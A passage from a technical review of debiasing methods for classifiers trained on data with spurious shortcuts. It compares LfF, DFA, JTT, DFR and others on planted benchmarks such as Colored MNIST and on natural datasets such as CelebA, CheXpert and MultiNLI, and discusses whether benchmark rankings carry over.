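$$\rho_- = \frac{p_s}{1 - p_s}\,\rho_+.$$

With skateboards, $\rho_+$ is 50 points and $\rho_-$ is $50 \times 8/92$, or 4.3 points. Both values of the bias attribute can be strongly predictive only if the attribute is split in about the same proportions as the target. If the classes are equally common and both $\rho_+$ and $\rho_-$ have to reach 90% of their maximum, $p_s$ must lie between 47.4% and 52.6%. For weaker biases that only have to reach 50% of the maximum, $p_s$ can be anywhere from a third to two thirds, so the claim that high prevalence implies matched proportions holds strictly only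 for near-perfect cues.

Matching the proportions of the target and the bias attribute does not produce high prevalence if those proportions are very uneven. For example, 5% of a set of X-rays might show a fracture and 5% a plaster cast. If a cast raises the chance of a fracture from 5% to 90.5%, then its absence raises the chance of no fracture from 95% to 99.5%. The magnitudes are 2.04 for a cast and 0.07 for no cast, so at a threshold of 0.1 only the 5% of X-rays with a cast carry a biased feature. High prevalence therefore requires both the target and the bias attribute to be split fairly evenly, which the benchmark recipe guarantees by pairing equally common classes with equally common colours.

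The proof covers only attributes with two values, and it doesn't show how often collected data meet the condition. Some do, such as CelebA, where Kuang and colleagues note in an appendix that heavy makeup and gender follow the same diagonal pattern as the planted benchmarks.

### Bias-neutral examples

In the invented table, a photograph of a cat on grass is neither aligned nor conflicting, because there is no shortcut based on grass. Kuang and colleagues call such examples bias-neutral. The table has 95 aligned examples, 5 conflicting ones and 900 neutral ones.

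These examples matter for methods like LfF, which weights each image by the biased network's share of the two networks' combined loss. Suppose that red marks the 7s in a set of coloured digits and that the other nine colours mean nothing. LfF then goes wrong as follows:

1. About nine images in ten have a colour that doesn't identify the digit. The biased network can reduce its loss on them only by reading the strokes, so it learns to do that.
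2. Its training loss, generalised cross-entropy, makes this worse, because neutral digits that it reads correctly keep nearly their full influence.
3. Its loss on neutral images becomes small. If it is 0.1 while the debiased network's loss is 0.4, the image's weight is 0.2.
4. The debiased network therefore learns little from the neutral images, although these are the ones that teach digit shapes without any help from colour. Its loss on them stays high, which keeps their weight low.

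Kuang and colleagues tracked the average weights on a dataset of this kind and confirmed that LfF neglects the neutral images. The biased network can also learn too much on an ordinary planted benchmark. According to *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective* (2024), the network's loss on Colored MNIST eventually falls faster for conflicting images than for aligned ones, so the conflicting images lose their extra weight. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the conflicting images kept their weight longer than the aligned ones.

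### Results with weak, rare and absent bias

To measure the damage, Kuang and colleagues built new versions of Colored MNIST (with coloured backgrounds) and Corrupted CIFAR-10. They varied how many of the ten bias values are biased and how often a biased value appears with its associated class. The magnitudes below come from their settings.

| Version | Biased values | Share with own class | Magnitude |
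|---|---|---|---|
| High magnitude, high prevalence | 10 of 10 | 98% | 3.20 |
| High magnitude, low prevalence | 1 of 10 | 98% | 3.20 |
| Low magnitude, low prevalence | 10 of 10 | 50% | 0.37 |
| Unbiased | none | 10% | 0 |

The high-prevalence version is the usual benchmark at a 2% conflicting ratio. The next table gives accuracy on bias-conflicting samples, except in the unbiased rows, which give accuracy on the whole test set. All figures are averages over three runs.

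| Dataset and version | Ordinary | LfF | DFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, high magnitude, high prevalence | 48.54 | 65.62 | 68.29 |
| Colored MNIST, high magnitude, low prevalence | 85.25 | 57.98 | 66.52 |
| Colored MNIST, low magnitude, low prevalence | 91.13 | 68.41 | 73.87 |
| Colored MNIST, unbiased | 94.14 | 70.19 | 75.24 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, high magnitude, high prevalence | 29.37 | 35.30 | 36.04 |
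| Corrupted CIFAR-10, high magnitude, low prevalence | 55.85 | 47.70 | 52.48 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, low magnitude, low prevalence | 62.50 | 55.03 | 55.45 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, unbiased | 67.91 | 52.04 | 58.50 |

Both debiasing methods beat ordinary training only on the standard kind of benchmark. On Colored MNIST, LfF beat ordinary training by 17 points in the standard setup, but trailed it by 27 points when a single colour was biased and by 23 when every colour was weakly biased.

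Most of the change comes from ordinary training, whose accuracy rises from 48.54% to 94.14% as the bias weakens. LfF's accuracy stays between 58% and 70% throughout, so something other than colour may be limiting it. Even with no bias to remove, it misclassifies three in ten digits.

Ordinary training worked well when only red was biased, although red was as predictive as the colours in the standard benchmark. The network had to learn digit shapes to classify images in the other nine colours, and it could use those shapes on red images too. This may be the most useful result for anyone worried about a rare cue in collected data, because a strong correlation in a tenth of the images did much less harm than the benchmark scores would suggest.

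On that version, LfF got 63.72% of the neutral images right, compared with 90.30% for ordinary training. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the figures were 54.58% and 65.75%. Neutral images make up about 90% of a balanced test set here and conflicting ones 9%, so reporting only aligned and conflicting accuracy would leave out most of the test.

### What debiasing costs when there is no bias

Someone with a new dataset usually doesn't know whether it is biased, so the unbiased rows matter. LfF lost 24 points on unbiased digits and 16 on unbiased photographs. It gains about 11 points of unbiased accuracy on the biased digits. If a dataset has either the standard strong bias or none, and a point of unbiased accuracy counts equally in both cases, LfF raises expected accuracy on digits only when the chance of bias is above 68%. For the photographs, where it gains less than 4 points, the chance must be above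 81%.

In *Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias*, however, LfF lost 2.7 points on unbiased digits, about a ninth of the loss reported by Kuang and colleagues, who used each method's published default settings and do not state how they chose checkpoints. Nobody seems to have run the two experiments side by side, so it isn't clear which figure is typical.

A debiasing method can also avoid losing accuracy on ordinary images. *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) trains an image generator on the biased data, then trains the helper network only on generated images, 1,000 per class. The helper never sees a real conflicting image, so it cannot memorise one. Real images that the helper gets badly wrong are treated as conflicting, and Group DRO then trains the final classifier on the resulting groups. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, with no corruptions, this method scored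 84.16%, compared with 83.26% for ordinary training. The paper gives no spread for these figures, so the 0.9-point difference is best read as no loss rather than a gain. The paper ran this test only on the Group DRO version. Testing its other version, which keeps LfF's weights and replaces only the helper, would have shown more directly whether the weights cause the loss.

### Weak points in the argument

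The label "low prevalence" doesn't fit the low-magnitude version, in which every colour matches its digit half the time and so has a magnitude of 0.37. That is well above the threshold of 0.1 used to calculate a prevalence of 0.08 for COCO and 0.15 for COMPAS, so by the same standard this version's prevalence is 1. Kuang and colleagues write that choosing a threshold for it is not intuitive, and they treat all its images as aligned or conflicting. If it has no neutral images, neglect of neutral images cannot explain why LfF did 23 points worse than ordinary training on it. A simpler explanation is that half the images are conflicting, so the biased network never finds a dominant shortcut and learns the digits instead, and its losses no longer separate useful images from the rest.

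This version is Colored MNIST at a 50% conflicting ratio, and the unbiased version is the same dataset at 90%. LfF beats ordinary training by 17 points at a 2% ratio, but trails it by 23 points at 50% and 24 points at 90%. Debiasing therefore starts to reduce accuracy somewhere between the usual benchmark range and 50%.

Kuang and colleagues also made a version with weak bias and real neutral images, in which only five colours are biased. They show that LfF gives the neutral images in this version low weights, but their accuracy tables do not include it. The version with one strongly biased colour is therefore the only one that tests prevalence directly.

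Even that version is a borderline case. If 98% of the 7s are red, hardly any green image is a 7, so green also carries some information. If each colour covers a tenth of the images, the published formula gives green a magnitude of 0.29, which is above the threshold, but swapping the two distributions gives 0.09, just below it. The idea of a neutral example is still useful, because green makes only one of the ten digits unlikely, but the measured prevalence depends on details that the definition leaves to convention.

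#### Few real examples

The biases in the low-prevalence datasets are also planted, and the evidence that these datasets resemble collected data comes from a few attribute pairs. Besides COCO and COMPAS, Kuang and colleagues show that race and income in the Adult census data, and age and creditworthiness in the German credit data, do not follow the diagonal pattern. These are well-known examples from fairness research, not a sample of datasets or their attributes.

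Prevalence also describes a pair of attributes rather than a whole dataset. Zhang, Fryer and colleagues point out in *Common Sense Bias Modeling for Classification Tasks* that collected datasets often contain many correlated features, while most debiasing work focuses on prominent ones such as digit colours or animal backgrounds. A photograph that is neutral for skateboards may conflict with some other cue. If a dataset had 20 independent cues and each affected 8% of the images, about 81% of the images would be affected by at least one. Nobody has reported an experiment testing whether LfF would neglect the remaining images or focus on one of the cues, as it did with two colours.

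COMPAS is also an awkward comparison because its label is a risk level assigned by an algorithm that people accuse of racial bias, whereas the correct label of a digit doesn't depend on its colour. A model that predicted the COMPAS labels perfectly would reproduce any racial bias in them. *Fairness and Disentanglement* (Li et al., 2025) compares two kinds of bias that the literature often confuses, including their causes and how to evaluate them. A low prevalence in COMPAS describes how its race and risk labels are distributed, but it is weak evidence about shortcuts in datasets where the correct label is known.

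#### The proposed remedy

Kuang and colleagues are arguing for their own method, Debias in Destruction (DiD), which destroys the target feature in the biased network's inputs so that the network can learn only the bias. For photographs and digits, DiD cuts each image into patches and shuffles them, which scrambles shapes but preserves colour. For text, it shuffles the words. The debiased network still trains on intact inputs.

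On digits, DiD recovers most of the accuracy that LfF loses relative to ordinary training. It raised LfF's conflicting accuracy from 68.41% to 91.03% in the low-magnitude version and from 57.98% to 90.54% in the version with one biased colour. On unbiased digits, it raised LfF's accuracy from 70.19% to 93.18%. The paper presents these results as gains over LfF, but ordinary training reached 91.13%, 85.25% and 94.14% in the same settings. DiD beat ordinary training on these measures only in the version with one biased colour, where its accuracy on the whole test set was slightly lower, at 89.12% against 89.82%.

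On Corrupted CIFAR-10, LfF with DiD was less accurate than ordinary training in all three of these settings, and by more than 10 points on unbiased photographs (57.29% against 67.91%). Kuang and colleagues suggest that shuffled patches still contain some texture and colour that identify the object. DiD therefore needs a transformation that removes the target and leaves the bias, and the user has to know enough about both to choose one. For hair colour in CelebA, Kuang and colleagues switched to grey images because shuffling would have kept the hair colour.

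The paper's experiments on collected text also only partly support its general conclusion that existing methods cannot handle real-world biases. On MultiNLI, where models decide whether one sentence follows from another and negation words are the misleading cue, Just Train Twice lowered worst-group accuracy from 76.41% to 73.02%. But on CivilComments, where models must recognise toxic comments and mentions of demographic groups are the cue, it raised worst-group accuracy from 50.87% to 59.49%. Adding DiD to Just Train Twice gave 75.73% on MultiNLI and 65.90% on CivilComments.

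### Related evidence from 2025 and 2026

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published replication of these experiments or reply to them. Other researchers have independently reached part of the same conclusion. In *MAVias*, Sarridis (2025) describes methods without bias labels as working in cases of extreme bias, where the target and bias labels match so closely that a classifier trained on the target can stand in for a bias detector. Kuang and colleagues criticise nearly the same assumption. In *BAdd*, Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2025) report that existing methods do very well on single planted biases but struggle with the combinations of biases that occur naturally in established datasets.

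Planted cues can also be harder to remove than natural ones. UrbanCars has two planted cues, the background and an object placed next to the car. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* tested three methods that ask a language model to name the likely bias and then remove it from a pretrained network's features. A plain linear classifier on the uncorrected features had a worst-group accuracy of 38.71%, while the three methods scored between 3.23% and 11.29%. The language model could guess a typical background for a type of car, but the pairing with an object was created by editing the images and doesn't match anything common in the world. Giving two of the methods the correct names of both cues raised their scores to only 17.74% and 20.97%. A likely explanation, according to the paper, is that the directions for the two cues overlap in the network's features, with a cosine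 similarity of 0.58, so removing one leaves part of the other for the classifier to use.

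## Whether benchmark rankings carry over to natural shortcuts

People often use benchmarks with planted shortcuts to choose a method. Someone who reads that DFA beats LfF on coloured digits might pick DFA for chest X-rays, but that makes sense only if the methods rank the same way on both. The datasets in this literature differ in how much of the correlation between shortcut and label is artificial.

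| Kind of dataset | Examples | What the makers did |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Colored MNIST, Biased MNIST | Painted a cue onto every image |
| Corrupted photographs | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Damaged real photographs in class-specific ways |
| Pasted backgrounds | Waterbirds | Put real birds in front of real but mismatched landscapes |
| Selected photographs | BFFHQ, BAR | Left each photograph alone and chose which to include |
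| Collected data | CelebA, CheXpert, CivilComments | Nothing, since the correlation came with the data |

CheXpert is a set of chest X-rays, and the task is to say whether each one shows a medical finding. The other datasets appeared in earlier sections.

### Benchmarks that disagree

In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) used the published results of SubpopBench, a library that runs 22 training methods on a common set of benchmarks. For each pair of benchmarks, they calculated the correlation between the methods' worst-group accuracies. The correlation was only mild between Waterbirds and CelebA, and it was negative between Waterbirds and NICO++, which contains photographs of common objects, plants and animals in settings such as grass, rock or water.

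Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) did best on Waterbirds but second worst on NICO++. It keeps an ordinarily trained network and retrains only the last layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from every group.

Method rankings differ between Waterbirds and NICO++, but not because every method is near the ceiling on one of them and the remaining differences are noise. Worst-group accuracy averaged 78.4% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on NICO++, but the standard deviation across methods was about the same, at 6.2 and 5.8 points. Bell and colleagues found similar disagreement in the results of WILDS, another collection of benchmarks.

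The top-ranked method can differ between evaluations even on the same dataset. DFR came first on Waterbirds in the published results, but LISA, which trains on blends of pairs of images, came first in Bell and colleagues' table. LISA scored 86.98%, and simply giving rare groups more weight in the loss scored 86.68%.

### Three tests of a benchmark

If benchmarks disagree, some may be poor measures of what they are supposed to measure. Bell and colleagues propose three properties that a useful benchmark should have.

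*ERM failure* means that ordinary training does much worse on some groups than on others, and it is measured as the standard deviation of the ordinary network's accuracy across groups. On ImageNetBG, a set of photographs whose backgrounds correlate with their classes, this is only 0.65 points, so there is no clear worst group for a debiasing method to improve.

*Discriminative power* means that different methods get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.

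*Convergent validity* means that a benchmark agrees more with similar benchmarks than with dissimilar ones. Testing for it requires a measure of similarity between benchmarks. Mutual information between the target and the bias attribute is inadequate because it measures how often the two occur together but not how easily a network can learn either. If every background in Waterbirds were replaced with noise, the bird and background labels would be just as correlated, but no network could use the background.

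They therefore define a statistic that depends on the model. They call it $K$, which here has nothing to do with the number of classes:

$$K = \log \frac{P(Y^{\mathrm{WG}} \mid X^{\mathrm{WG}}, M_{\mathrm{RW}})}{P(Y^{\mathrm{WG}} \mid X^{\mathrm{WG}}, M_{\mathrm{ERM}})}.$$

$X^{\mathrm{WG}}$ and $Y^{\mathrm{WG}}$ are the test examples and labels of the worst group. $M_{\mathrm{ERM}}$ is an ordinarily trained network, and $M_{\mathrm{RW}}$ is the same network trained with each example weighted inversely to the size of its group, which penalises use of the shortcut. $K$ measures how much better the reweighted network predicts the worst group. If the reweighted network typically gives a green 7 a probability of 0.45 of being a 7 and the ordinary network gives 0.20, the log ratio is $\ln(0.45/0.20) = 0.81$. A value near zero means reweighting doesn't help, so the shortcut is probably not why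 the worst group is hard.

They tested whether $K$ changes as expected when datasets are altered. It rose when they strengthened the spurious correlation in Waterbirds and CelebA, fell when they added noise to the Waterbirds backgrounds, and rose when they added noise to the birds. They also built Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, and its $K$ was 1.32, the same as for Waterbirds. Computing $K$ with Group DRO instead of reweighting gave nearly the same values, with a correlation of 0.97.

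The convergent validity score is the slope, with its sign reversed, of a straight line fitted to each benchmark's agreement with the others against the difference in $K$. A score of 0.24 means that the correlation between two rankings falls by about 0.24 for each unit of difference in $K$.

### Colored MNIST beside faces and X-rays

| Benchmark | $K$ | ERM failure | Discriminative power | Convergent validity |
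|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

MetaShift consists of photographs of cats and dogs, with indoor or outdoor scenes as the bias attribute.

Colored MNIST passes all three tests. It has the largest differences between groups of any benchmark tested, and its spread across methods is close to that of CheXpert. Its convergent validity is lower than that of the face and X-ray benchmarks but well above MultiNLI's.

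These results don't correspond to how artificial the datasets are. Waterbirds and Citybirds, whose makers pasted in the backgrounds, have the highest convergent validity, while MultiNLI, a text dataset with no planted cue, fails. Bell and colleagues attribute this failure to using MultiNLI for a purpose its makers never intended, not to the dataset itself. The two bird benchmarks had an advantage in this test because each has a near-copy in the comparison, with an identical $K$, and near-copies naturally agree.

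CelebA is 1.59 units of $K$ away from Colored MNIST, and Waterbirds is 0.52 away. If the fitted line holds, the Colored MNIST ranking's correlation with the CelebA ranking should be roughly 0.26 lower than its correlation with the Waterbirds ranking.

This row may not describe the ten-class dataset of the earlier sections. Bell and colleagues do not describe their Colored MNIST, but in a footnote on the dataset they cite the work on invariant risk minimisation, which uses the two-class version with some wrong labels. Their scores fit that version. LISA scored 71.09%, oversampling rare groups 70.99% and Group DRO 70.83%, as if all three had reached a ceiling set by the wrong labels.

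Those three scores also show that a benchmark can score high on the discriminative power test without separating the leading methods. The leading methods on Colored MNIST are within 0.3 points of each other, so its standard deviation of 22.45 points must come from methods that fail badly. The paper acknowledges that outliers can influence the standard deviation, and it gives no threshold for passing. ImageNetBG fails at 2.16, while a benchmark of animals and plants passes at 2.96, even though the shortcut in the animals and plants benchmark is practically useless by design.

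### Picking the nearest benchmark

The advice is to calculate a new dataset's $K$, find the valid benchmark with the closest $K$, and use the method that does best there. This requires labels for the bias attribute, because both the reweighting and the choice of the worst group depend on them. It also requires the same type of network throughout. Bell and colleagues left CivilComments out of their test of this approach because the only other text benchmark, MultiNLI, had failed the validity test.

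They tested the advice on eight datasets, treating each in turn as new. The table compares it with two simpler policies. The first uses the method with the best average over all benchmarks, which is Group DRO. The second uses the method with the best average over only the valid benchmarks, which is ReSample. ReSample draws examples from rare groups more often. Scores are worst-group accuracies.

| New dataset | Group DRO | ReSample | Nearest benchmark and its best method | Score |
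|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.22 | 85.37 | CheXpert: CBLoss | 87.41 |
| CheXpert | 71.82 | 74.21 | Citybirds: ReWeight | 73.95 |
| Citybirds | 89.46 | 88.16 | Waterbirds: LISA | 88.52 |
| Colored MNIST | 70.83 | 70.99 | Waterbirds: LISA | 71.09 |
| MetaShift | 75.90 | 80.00 | Colored MNIST: LISA | 72.31 |
| NICO++ | 33.33 | 35.56 | MetaShift: ReSample | 35.56 |
| Waterbirds | 84.79 | 85.57 | Citybirds: ReWeight | 86.68 |
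| Dollar Street | 58.65 | 58.81 | NICO++: Focal | 59.25 |

The paper counts the nearest-benchmark policy as successful on five of the eight datasets, including a tie with ReSample on NICO++. Most of the differences are small. Averaged over all eight, the policy scores 71.85%, Group DRO 71.50% and ReSample 72.33%, so always using ReSample would have done slightly better.

The policy loses mainly because of MetaShift, the only dataset for which Colored MNIST was the nearest benchmark. LISA scored highest on Colored MNIST, a tenth of a point ahead of ReSample, but on MetaShift's photographs it did worse than both alternatives and scored almost 8 points below ReSample. One case is not much evidence, but it is this experiment's only direct test of choosing a method for photographs by its results on coloured digits.

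Dollar Street is the most realistic case. It contains photographs of household objects from around the world, grouped by geographic region, and the networks sort them into 42 classes. Earlier research had found that image classifiers do worse on photographs from outside Western countries. The nearest benchmark was NICO++, where the best method was focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently. Focal loss improved on Group DRO by 0.60 points and on ReSample by 0.44. These gains could be noise, since they are small and the spread over the three training runs was not published. Dollar Street also has a low $K$, which Bell and colleagues take as a sign that shortcuts are not its main difficulty. Debiasing methods may therefore be unsuited to it.

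### Which part of a ranking is stable

The top position may be the least stable part of a ranking. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) compare their method, SAGE, with published results on Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift. SAGE clusters the training images by appearance, without using bias labels. It then fine-tunes an image generator to produce images of each class in each cluster, and generates more images of the rare combinations. The table gives worst-group accuracy, ordered by the Waterbirds score.

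| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | 92.9 | 88.3 | 72.8 |
| DaC | 92.3 | 81.9 | 78.3 |
| Group DRO | 89.9 | 88.9 | – |
| SAGE | 89.5 | 85.7 | 79.1 |
| CnC | 88.5 | 88.8 | – |
| JTT | 86.7 | 81.1 | 64.6 |
| MaskTune | 86.4 | 78.0 | 66.3 |
| LfF | 78.0 | 77.2 | – |
| Ordinary training | 73.2 | 44.6 | 64.2 |

The last four methods rank in the same order on Waterbirds and CelebA, but the order of the first five differs. From Waterbirds to CelebA, DaC, which recombines parts of images, drops from second to fifth, and CnC, which uses contrastive learning, rises from fifth to second. On MetaShift, DFR drops from first to third. So the Waterbirds results, which rely on pasted backgrounds, would have correctly shown that all of these methods beat ordinary training on CelebA and that LfF was the weakest of them, but not which one to choose.

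The agreement is probably overstated. Most of the scores come from the papers that introduced the methods, whose authors had tuned them for these well-known datasets. Two of the first five methods also use group labels directly. Group DRO uses them for training, and DFR uses them to retrain the last layer.

Published results for LfF and DFA on other datasets are less consistent. Kuang and colleagues tested both methods on BAR, NICO (photographs of objects in varied settings) and Waterbirds. The figures are best compared within each row.

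| Dataset | Ordinary | LfF | DFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAR | 35.32 | 37.73 | 59.11 |
| NICO | 42.61 | 51.69 | 39.73 |
| Waterbirds | 56.53 | 50.02 | 56.75 |

DFA beats LfF on coloured digits. It also leads LfF by 21 points on BAR, but on NICO it trails LfF by 12 points and is worse than ordinary training. On Waterbirds, LfF is the worst of the three. It scores 50% with a standard deviation of 0.00, which, with two classes, suggests that the network assigned nearly every image to the same class.

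ReBias's large lead over LfF on Colored MNIST also disappears on BAR. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, ReBias led by 18 points on Colored MNIST at the 0.5% ratio. On BAR, Nam and colleagues measured 59.74% for ReBias and 62.98% for LfF, against 51.85% for ordinary training. The 3-point difference is less than two standard errors, so LfF may not be better than ReBias on BAR.

### What LfF costs on faces

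Changing the dataset can change how much aligned accuracy a method loses, as well as its ranking. On Colored MNIST, LfF raised conflicting accuracy but lowered the implied aligned accuracy from about 100% to 62%. Nam and colleagues also tested it in 2020 on CelebA, with gender as the bias attribute and either blond hair or heavy makeup as the target. With two classes, the aligned accuracy is twice the unbiased accuracy minus the conflicting accuracy.

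| Target and method | Unbiased | Conflicting | Implied aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair: ordinary | 70.25 | 52.52 | 88.0 |
| Hair: LfF | 84.24 | 81.24 | 87.2 |
| Hair: Group DRO | 85.43 | 83.40 | 87.5 |
| Makeup: ordinary | 62.00 | 33.75 | 90.3 |
| Makeup: LfF | 66.20 | 45.48 | 86.9 |
| Makeup: Group DRO | 64.88 | 50.24 | 79.5 |

For hair colour, LfF gained 29 points of accuracy on conflicting faces and lost less than one point on aligned ones, which is within the noise of three runs. The gap between the two accuracies shrank from 35 points to 6. Results on coloured digits alone would have greatly overstated LfF's loss on aligned faces.

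One likely reason is that gender is a one-sided cue for hair colour. Few men in CelebA are blond, so "man" is good evidence against blond hair, but "woman" is poor evidence for it because many women have dark hair. These dark-haired women count as bias-conflicting and give the network many examples that contradict the shortcut. Nam and colleagues also started from pretrained weights for CelebA but trained their digit network from scratch. They did not test either explanation.

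The ordinary network's 52.52% accuracy overstates how well it classifies blond men because the figure also includes dark-haired women, the more common conflicting group. If the network classified 95% of the dark-haired women correctly, it would have classified only about 10% of the blond men correctly.

On the same photographs, LfF closed 83% of the gap between aligned and conflicting accuracy for hair but only 27% for makeup, and it lost about 3 points on aligned faces. This is surprising because makeup and gender are the CelebA pair whose distribution looks most like that of a benchmark with a planted shortcut. Perhaps makeup is hard to separate visually from the other features that distinguish women's faces from men's. The size of LfF's gain therefore doesn't carry over even between two natural attributes in the same dataset.

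On the makeup task, Group DRO ranked above LfF in accuracy on conflicting faces but below it in unbiased accuracy, because it lost almost 11 points on aligned faces. Nam and colleagues attribute this to Group DRO's focus on the worst group.

### When the direction reverses

Most debiasing methods that help on planted cues also help on strong natural ones. The exceptions occur where the shortcut isn't the main problem. Results for Just Train Twice (JTT) include both cases. The table adds CelebA and Group DRO to the text results of Kuang and colleagues given earlier. Each entry lists worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy.

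| Dataset | Ordinary | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 76.41 / 80.1 | 73.02 / 80.51 | 78.67 / 82.11 |
| CivilComments | 50.87 / 92.06 | 59.49 / 91.25 | 80.20 / 83.92 |
| CelebA | 45.56 / 95.75 | 73.13 / 80.49 | 91.49 / 91.96 |

JTT lost 3 points on MultiNLI, gained 9 on CivilComments and gained 28 on CelebA. $K$ rises in the same order, from −0.15 to 1.00 and 2.39. Only the two text values are directly comparable, because they come from the same language model, while CelebA's comes from an image network. Three datasets can't establish a rule, but $K$ seems to be a reasonable warning sign. On MultiNLI, reweighting known groups didn't help the worst one, so a method that has to guess the groups had little chance of helping it.

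JTT's effect on average accuracy also varies. It barely changed average accuracy on the text datasets but lowered it by 15 points on CelebA. Group DRO, which uses the group labels, raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA much more than JTT did and lowered average accuracy by only 4 points. The published JTT scores on CelebA, which Luo and colleagues quote, are 81.1% for the worst group and 88.0% on average. Both are about 8 points higher than in this experiment, so the size of the gain depends on who runs the method, even on the same dataset.

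### Validation data on planted and natural benchmarks

Many of the good results on natural data rely on a validation set with group labels. In results Luo and colleagues list for CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell from 81.1% to 40.6% for JTT and from 77.2% to 24.4% for LfF when the validation set had no group labels. Ordinary training scored 44.6%, so both methods went from far better than ordinary training to worse. The same happened to DFA on Colored MNIST when the validation set had the same bias as the training set, so this weakness does carry over from digits to faces.

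The published average accuracies need a correction. They are identical with and without group labels, at 88.0% for JTT and 85.1% for LfF, which is very unlikely for networks whose worst-group accuracies differ so much. Someone probably copied the averages from one setting to the other.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether generated images can replace real balanced validation data. They trained an ordinary network on the original data, then retrained its last layer on either real images balanced across labelled groups or generated images balanced across clusters. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with the number of images in brackets.

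| Dataset | Real images | Generated, small set | Generated, medium set | Generated, large set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 89.7 (532) | 84.1 (312) | 88.6 (468) | 85.9 (624) |
| CelebA | 62.8 (728) | 80.2 (376) | 82.6 (564) | 79.5 (752) |
| MetaShift | 69.5 (68) | 62.6 (44) | 68.5 (88) | 73.4 (132) |

Real images worked better than generated ones on Waterbirds, where the bias was planted, but generated images worked better on CelebA and in one of three cases on MetaShift. The proposed explanation is that the labelled groups in Waterbirds capture the bias completely, because its makers varied only the background, while groups in natural data are more mixed. For example, a dataset with equal numbers of blond men and blond women can still leave out most kinds of blond men. Balancing finer clusters might correct for that.

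The CelebA figures only weakly support this idea, though it is plausible. Standard DFR draws several balanced subsets and adds a penalty that keeps the retrained layer simple, and this experiment did neither. It reached 62.8% on real CelebA images, 25.5 points below DFR's published 88.3%. That published score is also higher than the score of any generated set. On Waterbirds and MetaShift, the experiment's scores are only about 3 points below the published ones. The experiment may therefore show mainly that a simplified DFR works badly on CelebA.

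Adding SAGE's generated images to the training set had a steadier effect. Without last-layer retraining, they raised worst-group accuracy by 4.3 points on Waterbirds, 5.2 on CelebA and 6.1 on MetaShift. The same number of images from an unadapted generator changed it by −2.7, −0.5 and +1.4 points. SAGE's gain is the clearest case here of an effect that keeps its direction and rough size from a planted benchmark to natural ones, although each figure comes from a single random seed.

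### One study across the whole range

Most comparisons between planted and natural data mix results from different laboratories. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, avoid this by applying five correction methods to the same biased networks on five datasets:

- Squares is fully synthetic. The target is the brightness of a small red square and the cue is the brightness of the background.
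- CelebA Smiling has a planted watermark whose opacity goes with smiling.
- CelebA Blond has no added cue, but the researchers selected photographs to strengthen the link between hair colour and gender.
- Camelyon17 contains microscope images of tissue from two hospitals, with different colour casts. The researchers selected images so that the hospital predicts cancer.
- Follicles contains microscope images of ovarian follicles. The task is to recognise their stage of growth, and their size is a natural but invalid cue.

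Two of the methods, DFR and Group DRO, are standard. P-ClArC removes a bias direction from the network's activations, much like the corrections described earlier, and RR-ClArC fine-tunes the network with a penalty on sensitivity to that direction. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) edits each image until the network's prediction changes. A teacher, either a human expert or an unbiased model, then checks whether the true class changed as well. If the true class did not change, the edit altered only the cue, and CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with its original label.

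Overall, the three methods based on explanations of the network's decisions generally did better than DFR and Group DRO, and CFKD improved generalisation most consistently. This gives some support for recommending CFKD on both synthetic and real data, but it does not imply that all five methods rank in the same order on Squares and Follicles.

Methods for finding the bias carried over to natural shortcuts less well than methods for correcting it. Four of the five correction methods need group labels, and Delzer and Bender tried to obtain them with SpRAy, which clusters heat maps of the pixels that influenced each decision. In their illustration, half of the zeros in a coloured MNIST are red, and the heat maps fall into two clean clusters. Clustering is harder on CelebA Blond because gender shows in many small features, such as beard, hairstyle and eyebrows. They conclude that SpRAy struggles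 with complex features and severe imbalance.

The datasets still differ in ways unrelated to how natural the cue is. In the symmetric versions of the first four, 2% of the images are conflicting, compared with 272 of 1,507, or 18%, in Follicles. A method could rank differently on Follicles because of that ratio alone. The asymmetric versions are closer to the uneven pattern that Kuang and colleagues found in collected data, where one value of the cue predicts its class 96% of the time and the other 66%.

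Delzer and Bender report that small datasets also make model selection and tuning unreliable. The first four datasets have 800 training images and 200 validation images, which leaves 8 training images and 2 validation images in each rare group. With two validation images, a group's accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100%. If one version of a method truly gets 70% of a rare group right and another gets 50%, the better version scores higher less than half the time, ties about 35% of the time and scores lower 17% of the time. Delzer and Bender chose this size because medical datasets are often this small.

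Their test sets are much larger, except for Follicles, which has only about 150 test images. About 12 of these are small growing follicles, the rarest group, so one image changes that group's accuracy by about 8 points. Rankings by worst-group accuracy are therefore least certain on Follicles, the dataset with the most natural cue.
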